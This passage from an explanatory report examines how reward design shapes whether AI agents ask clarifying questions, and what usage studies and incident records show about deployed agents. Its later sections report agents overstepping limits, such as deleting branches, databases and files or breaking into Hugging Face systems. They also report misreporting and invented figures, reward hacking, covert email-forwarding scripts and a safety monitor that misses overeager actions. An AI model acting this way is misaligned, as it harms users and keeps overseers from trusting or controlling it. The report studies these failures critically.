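| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 23.0 | 44.8 |
| Task and questions | 55.5 | 87.2 | 26.6 | 47.4 |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 26.6 | 47.7 |

Sun and colleagues write that the interaction score fell notably when they rewarded the agent only for the task. But in the final results, that score fell by about one point in coding and rose by two in research. The agent's score for respecting users' preferences clearly fell, by 12 points in coding and 17 in research.

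On the coding task, the copy trained on the task reward alone also matched the copy trained on the full reward. It may have learned to get missing information from the user, or it may have become better at searching without asking. It is unclear which happened, because the interaction score does not count questions and Sun and colleagues do not report how often this copy asked.

They do report that after they removed the reward for good questions, the agent asked more and more questions that users could not answer or had to research. If rewarding finished tasks always suppressed questions, one would expect fewer. But this version of the agent presumably still had the preference reward, and one type of simulated user wanted at least three questions, so the task reward alone did not cause the increase.

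Training on the function-finding task also led the model to ask more questions on a harder task, program repair. On 100 vague repair requests, the average number of questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8, and the success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. On precise repair requests, the success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

### Rewarding information

Li and colleagues designed CIGAsk to reward a question even when the final answer does not reveal how much the question helped. They take a frozen copy of the model and measure how much the user's reply raises the probability it gives to the correct answer:

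gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply).

The reward is 0.3 times the gain, which is first limited to between −0.5 and 2. Suppose the frozen copy gives the programmer's two remaining branches probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and her reply settles which one she meant. The gain is 0.36 if she meant the first branch and 1.20 if she meant the second. The probability-weighted average is 0.61, for a reward of about 0.18.

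When Li and colleagues measured the model's gain using the model being trained rather than a frozen copy, F1 after training was 60.7 instead of 79.5, and the model asked about 23.3% of ambiguous questions instead of 87.3%.

A reward for information can only reinforce questions that the model already asks. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus or penalty that depends on whether annotators labelled the request ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, while answering one directly has no effect.

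The outcome-only copy described earlier comes from an experiment that removed these rewards in turn. The table shows the percentage results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Rewards used | Answer F1 | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 58.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Outcome only | 68.3 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| Outcome and information | 73.6 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
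| Outcome and bonus | 74.4 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| All three | 79.5 | 87.3 | 26.0 |

After training with the outcome reward, the model asked for clarification slightly more often than before, and more often when the question was ambiguous. But it never asked before training, so its rate could not have fallen. Testing whether the reward suppresses questions would require starting with a model that already asks them.

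The bonus had by far the largest effect on how often the model asked for clarification. The information reward mainly made the model's clarifying questions more useful. Adding it to the outcome reward and the bonus raised F1 from 70.0 to 76.8 on the questions where the model had asked for clarification. Without the bonus, failed clarifying questions became about twice as common. The model often wrote a clarifying question and then a plausible answer without waiting for the user.

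Each copy comes from a single training run, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. For example, the rate of asking about ambiguous questions was 87.3% with a bonus of 0.3 but 78.9% with a bonus of 0.5, a drop that is hard to explain by a stronger incentive. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between 8.7% and 87.3%.

### When an informative answer is worth nothing

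A reply can settle what the user wants and still leave the agent no better off. Huang and colleagues, whose example of two flights on the same airline illustrated this earlier, built CLEAT around a measure they call residual query value:

value of a question = expected result if the agent asks it now − expected result if the agent carries on as it would have.

Both terms depend on the agent's current policy. In the programmer's case, carrying on means deleting the first branch, for an expected result of 0.7. Her reply contains the same information however the agent uses it, but the value of asking changes. An agent that always follows her reply gets 0.9 after the penalty for asking, so the question is worth 0.2. An agent that follows it only half the time, and otherwise deletes the first branch, gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.75, so the question is worth 0.05. If the agent always ignores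 her reply, the question is worth −0.1.

The value of asking changes during training. It rises as the agent learns to use replies and falls as the agent gets better at working without them. Prompting the agent to ask now adds little if it would soon have asked the same question anyway.

CLEAT estimates a question's value by comparing attempts with and without it. A small predictor, called the controller, uses the differences to learn which questions are worth trying. It guides later training runs and can also signal when the finished agent should ask.

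Huang and colleagues compared this value-based guidance with guidance based on information gain, using Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Value-based guidance gave the better average result in all six settings. Guidance based on information gain did worse than no guidance in two customer-service settings, by 3.3 points for an airline and 2.0 for a telecoms company. Huang and colleagues suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed to finish the task. Scores in these settings varied by two or three points between training runs, so the evidence that guidance based on information gain lowered them is weak.

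The researchers also trained a copy of the model on task results alone, using GRPO. The IN3 test measures how often an agent asks about vague instructions and proceeds with complete ones. The untrained model made the right choice in 65.7% of cases, the copy trained on task results in 66.1%, and a copy trained on demonstrations in 77.5%. CLEAT reached 84.0%. In a travel-planning test, training on task results raised the score from 26.7 to 42.3. Rewarding task results alone therefore made the model better at travel planning but not noticeably better at deciding when to ask.

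The IN3 score combines two kinds of mistake, so it could stay the same even if one kind became more common and the other less. CLEAT's own score partly reflects help from the controller, which is software outside the model that chooses from a fixed menu of questions. In travel planning, the trained model scored 63.7 with the controller and 59.5 without it, so most of the improvement there was in the model itself.

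### Asking too much

A reward for questions can replace one fault with another. Each method has some way of limiting questions, as the table shows.

| Method | What limits questions | Result when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Double-turn preferences | A tie goes to the direct answer | Llama 2 was barely better than chance at telling which requests were ambiguous |
| HiL-Bench training | 0.1 off for each useless question | The tasks always had gaps |
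| PPP | 0.1 off for an unanswerable question, 0.5 off for a burdensome one | The agent asked much less often than with vague requests |
| CIGAsk | 0.3 off for asking about a clear request | The main model asked about 26.0% of clear requests |
| CLEAT | Any penalty that the test itself sets | The IN3 score of 84.0% includes complete requests |

Some of these limits are very loose. In double-turn training, a question is preferred to a direct answer if it helps even one more simulated user, however little it helps and however much it annoys the rest. In a HiL-Bench task with four gaps, finding a new gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward and a useless question subtracts 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap, so the agent can ask five useless questions for every useful one and still gain reward.

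CIGAsk's expected bonus is higher for asking than for answering whenever the chance that a request is ambiguous exceeds one third. If p is that chance, the expected bonus is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for answering, and the two are equal at p = 1/3. In the dataset that Li and colleagues used, only 16% of questions are ambiguous. At the rates in their results, roughly three in five of the trained model's clarifying questions were about clear requests.

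The same rewards do not always lead to over-asking. A version built on Google's Gemma 2 asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. When Li and colleagues gave their main model two sets of general factual questions, it asked for clarification on 5.6% of the first and 9.4% of the second. Annotators have judged more than half of the questions in the second set ambiguous, so the model may have asked too little there, although Li and colleagues see the low rates as a sign of restraint.

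A model can ask fewer questions without completing fewer tasks. *Asking What Matters* describes CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter module that writes clarifying questions for software tasks. Training rewarded it for asking about information that affects success and that users can realistically provide. CLARITI matched GPT-5's success rate on incomplete problem reports while asking 41% fewer questions.

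A fixed penalty does not account for how much harm a mistake would do, which is part of what makes a question worthwhile. The rewards in HiL-Bench, PPP and CIGAsk do not distinguish a harmful mistake from a harmless failure, so an agent trained on them has no particular reason to ask more readily before deleting a branch than before editing a draft.

### Dependence on simulated users

All these experiments used programs to simulate users, because reinforcement learning needs far more replies than people could easily supply. CIGAsk gives the clearest evidence of how much the choice of program matters. Li and colleagues kept the rewards the same and replaced GPT-4o, which normally played the user, with smaller open models. When a 7-billion-parameter model played the user, the trained model asked for clarification on 85.6% of ambiguous questions, nearly the same as with GPT-4o. With a 3-billion-parameter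 model, it asked on only 46.2%, and its F1 fell from 79.5 to 67.7.

In eight cases that Li and colleagues checked by hand, the smaller simulator's reply matched the user's intended meaning only once, while the 7-billion-parameter simulator's reply matched every time. When asked which expense the user meant, for example, the smaller one named research and development instead of selling and administration. This supports the idea that a lack of useful replies during training can make a model less likely to ask questions, although the evidence comes from single runs in which the ambiguity bonus was also present.

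Other simulators also make mistakes. In a test, the program that answers questions in HiL-Bench recognised 91% of relevant questions. At that rate, about one relevant question in eleven would be penalised as useless.

Changing the simulator after training made less difference. Sun and colleagues trained their agent with GPT-5 Nano as the user and tested it with four other OpenAI models. The coding task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, so the agent had not merely learned to exploit one simulator. But simulators from one company may all be more patient than people and give more complete replies. Zhou's comparison with human users, described earlier, found that people left out the crucial fact far more often than an ordinary simulator did. An agent trained with such simulators could learn to ask questions that are less useful with real users.

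### Changing a habit and explaining it

These experiments show that rewards can change how often and how well models ask, but not that rewards caused models to ask too little in the first place. A bonus for questions might work by overcoming a habit learned from demonstrations, or by teaching a skill the model never had. In CLEAT's comparison, demonstrations improved the choice between asking and proceeding by about 12 points without any reward, so a shortage of good examples remains a plausible cause.

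The model copies trained only on outcomes come closest to testing why models proceed despite missing information. They showed little sign that an outcome reward suppresses questions when a user replies. Asking rose slightly in CIGAsk, while the IN3 score in CLEAT's comparison and PPP's interaction score changed little. These results fit better with outcome rewards failing to teach models to ask well. They do not rule out suppression in commercial training, where there may be no user to reply and the model may start with a stronger habit of asking.

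The experiment proposed earlier, which trains one copy of a model with a user who replies and another without, would be a direct test if the original model already asked questions at sensible times. If only the copy without replies stopped asking, the missing replies would be the cause. If both stopped, the outcome reward would be the more likely cause, provided that the replies had helped the copy that received them succeed. A similar experiment for human feedback would train two copies on the same pairs of questions and answers, one with labels from raters who saw only the next response and the other with labels from raters who also saw what followed.

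## What is seen in deployed agents

The training experiments used small models and simulated users, so they don't show how often commercial agents guess with real users. Only the companies that run these agents can see ordinary sessions. Everyone else learns mainly about cases bad enough for someone to report.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

The most detailed published study of ordinary use appears to be Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026, along with about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude classified the data. The researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

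In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Users who had completed about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. If the researchers counted questions and interruptions in the same way, Claude Code probably asked in more than 5% of its turns. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

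An agent that weighed the value of each question might behave like this, since a hard task leaves more to decide. But hard tasks also take longer, which gives the agent more chances to ask. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, where the agent proposes a plan before acting, may affect the results.

Of Claude Code's stops, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 21% to get diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to get missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval for an action. So only about one stop in eight was plainly a response to an underspecified request, though a choice between approaches may also concern something the user left open.

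The study does not measure how often Claude Code guessed when it should have asked. The closest figure is that users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32% of interruptions. If that share holds for experienced users, they interrupted for these reasons in about 3% of turns. Wrong guesses could be rarer than that, because some of the corrections must concern ordinary errors. They could also be much more common, because users cannot interrupt a guess they don't notice, and many will correct the agent in their next message instead of interrupting it.

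Most wrong guesses were probably easy to undo. Only 0.8% of the million actions by customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude identified some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, and Anthropic considers these figures upper bounds.

The usage data describe one company's product, and mostly software work. No other developer appears to have published comparable figures. OpenAI described six cases of unwanted behaviour in September 2026, but cautioned that they were individual instances and did not reflect how often such behaviour occurs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

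### Why approval is a weak substitute for a question

For a long time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes before it carried them out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate could simply mean that most commands are safe, so the better evidence of inattention is an experiment from the same announcement. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands. The researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they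 had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, these prompts would be a reliable safeguard only if people were far more careful with their own files than the testers were.

Even an attentive user learns less from a permission prompt than from a good clarifying question. Suppose the agent has found two branches that could be the old one the programmer meant. A permission prompt shows her a command with one branch name, which she can approve or reject. She does not learn that there was a second candidate or that the agent was unsure, because the same kind of prompt appears when the agent has no doubts. A clarifying question would show her both names.

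In the earlier example, the agent's first choice was right with probability 0.7, and a clear answer from the programmer was worth 0.3. If she caught a wrong branch at the rate the testers caught dangerous commands (0.136), and then named the right one, the prompt would be worth 0.3 × 0.136, or about 0.04. She might do better than the testers because she knows which branch she meant, or worse because a command that deletes the wrong branch looks just like one that deletes the right branch.

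Users seem to pay more attention when the agent asks them to decide something. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, though this may be partly because plans contain more that is worth changing. A user who reads a plan can correct a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it.

In Anthropic's usage study, new users let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. If the agent doesn't ask a question in such a session, there may be no other chance to catch a wrong guess before it takes effect.

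Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have run in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model checks risky actions in place of the user, and when it blocks one, Claude either looks for a safer way or asks the user. Some questions may therefore result from the check rather than from the agent's own doubt, so counts of questions in Claude Code after that date will be a weaker measure of the model's own judgement.

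### Measurements of acting beyond the request

Developers publish some information about oversteps in system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in tests and early use. Anthropic says the card for Claude Opus 4.6 documents a pattern it calls overeagerness, in which the model takes initiative the user did not intend. Anthropic's work on auto mode adds two measurements from real sessions.

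In the first, engineers collected 52 overeager actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The automatic check missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses they examined, the check had correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change is not permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Even a model used only to judge permission can misjudge what a vague request allows. The 52 actions were picked because they were oversteps, so they can't be used to estimate how often Claude oversteps.

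The second measurement comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from customers who had agreed to share their data. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Because flagged sessions already looked suspicious, the rate across all sessions must be much lower. The comparison between the two modes is also uncertain, because people who choose auto mode may use it for different work.

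### What the incident databases count

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases as of May 2026. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of models' abilities, 21 from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

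The list is selective at every step. METR found more than 100 solutions in its tests that it judged to be cheating and included those that seemed most interesting on a quick review. Nearly half of the list comes from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. METR also cannot rule out much worse cases that companies missed or did not disclose. METR scores overreach by how far the agent *knowingly* exceeded its task, so the list would normally exclude an agent that deleted the wrong branch while honestly trying to guess the right one.

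*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the beginnings of an observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, that relies on users' posts on the social network X. The researchers looked for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want, and for related behaviour that might precede it. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained suitable keywords and included an image or a link to a conversation. One language model discarded about 95% of them. A second scored the rest from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, and posts that scored at least 5 counted. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents, 516 of which scored exactly 5.

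The second model was instructed to treat any doubtful case as an ordinary error, and ordinary errors score below 5. Most plain guesses should therefore be missing from the totals, as they are from METR's list. That is sensible for a study of scheming, but it means the totals are a poor measure of how often agents proceed without information they need.

The monthly count rose from 65 at the start of the study to 319 at the end, while posts that passed the first screening increased by a factor of only 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use this comparison to show that the rise was more than increased talk about misbehaving AI. The comparison does not correct for increased use. Claude Code's user base alone doubled between January and mid-February 2026, according to Anthropic, and more use would produce more incidents even if agents behaved as before.

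The observatory has since recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, most of them posted by software developers, Eastern Eye reports. It recorded more than 300 in July, almost double the June total, according to Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, a Romanian report based on an article in *The Guardian*. That is about as many as in the month to mid-March, so if the method stayed the same, the monthly count must have fallen in between.

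None of these totals gives a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions they came from. Suppose users post 100 incidents a month about each of two agents, but the first runs a million sessions and the second runs ten million. The first agent's rate is ten times higher, provided both groups of users are equally likely to notice and post about a problem. The observatory believes it misses many incidents. Even with better reporting, its count would not measure guessing, because its rules would exclude most of the guesses that users reported.

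### Guesses, ignored limits and misunderstood settings

Individual cases are more useful than totals here, because they sometimes reveal whether information was missing and whether the agent knew it.

The clearest examples of agents guessing come from Anthropic's internal incident log. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have belonged to someone else. In both cases, a short question would have clarified what the user meant. Anthropic adapted these examples to explain its product, so they are evidence that agents make such guesses in real work, but not evidence of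 why.

A better-known case is harder to classify. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, causing a 30-hour outage. In a summary labeled as AI-generated, the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. The agent may have guessed at something the request left out, misread a clear instruction, or misjudged how much its command would delete. The cause is also unclear in a July 2026 report in the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*, in which an investor said that an agent in OpenAI's Codex had accidentally deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup.

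Sometimes an agent recognises a limit and goes on anyway. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed. A research model needed test cryptocurrency, which has no monetary value, and could not get any in the usual way. It found some in an account that was not its own. Its written reasoning raised the question of whether using the funds was ethical, then treated them as effectively abandoned. The model spent some and left their origin out of its final report. OpenAI concluded that the model needed the owner's consent but had relied on its own view of whether anyone would be harmed.

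This agent knew what the task required, so it didn't need to ask what the user meant. It noticed that it lacked permission and supplied the answer itself. The case supports the finding from tests that noticing a problem does not always make an agent stop. But it happened during training, not in deployment, and there may have been nobody to ask.

Two of the cases that OpenAI disclosed in September are closer to the boundary. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes a user who wanted a list of large lakes. The model found the answer, but its instructions called for a citation from the web, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and cited that without asking the user. It could have asked whether the citation was worth publishing a file for, or explained that it had none. In the other case, a model could not find some earnings figures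 and invented them. The user had asked for the figures because he did not have them, so a clarifying question would not have helped, and the model should have admitted that it had failed to find them.

A user can also misunderstand what he has allowed an agent to do. Mint reports that Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer his pickup address. Robb later realised that he had set the relevant permission to "Always", though he had expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta said that the agent had not breached his privacy controls and promised to make the permission prompt clearer. Based on the "Always" setting, Muse appeared to have permission. Asking Robb to confirm the sale would still have been a small inconvenience compared with the harm of a mistake, but the fault lies at least as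 much in the prompt as in the agent's decision.

Of these cases, only the ones from Anthropic's log clearly involve an agent that guessed what an incomplete request meant when the user could have told it. Press accounts often group these cases together as agents putting the goal before the rules, which hides the difference between an agent that should ask more questions and one that should obey a limit it already knows.

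### What developers say about causes

Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, where it misjudges what an action will affect. These categories describe the behaviour but do not identify which part of training causes it. Anthropic also says that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. Claude Code's behaviour therefore results from both that training and whatever rewards Anthropic gives for finished work, and outsiders cannot separate their effects.

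OpenAI told Axios that its incidents resulted from insufficient security controls and from models that had advanced faster than it expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. That explains why nobody stopped the models, but not why they acted as they did. A columnist in Mint writes that AI is doing exactly what companies trained it to do, which is to pursue goals and recover from setbacks, but she also admits that nobody knows why agents ignore their limits. Her claim about training may be right, but she infers it from the incidents, which would look the same if the agents had learned the behavior from demonstrations.

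OpenAI has some evidence that agents were rewarded in training after they got around missing or broken tools. In July 2026, agents it was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says in its summary of the incident that the models were running with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. When the company then examined its training, it found a run in which agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken. Some of these agents received a positive reward afterwards, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One agent that had to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward for success.

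This is more than interpretation, because OpenAI could see both the rewards and the change in behaviour during the run. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by unintended means, as common in training and evaluations. It adds that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Still, OpenAI claims only that rewards of this kind can reinforce the behaviour and that its training may have done so. Showing how much those rewards contributed to the break-in would require a second copy of the model, trained without them.

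The finding also concerns a different failure. The agents in that run knew what to produce but had no proper way to produce it, whereas the agent that deleted old branches did not know which ones the user meant. Both failures might stem from outcome rewards, which give no credit for stopping to report an obstacle. But a wrong guess about what the user meant usually earns no reward if the tests check for the intended meaning, while the agent that copied the program received full reward. There is therefore stronger evidence that training reinforces workarounds than that it reinforces guesses.

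Other parts of training can also have unwanted effects. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly forward outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the company suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. If so, training meant to make an agent safer can lead it to overstep, even without a reward for completing tasks.
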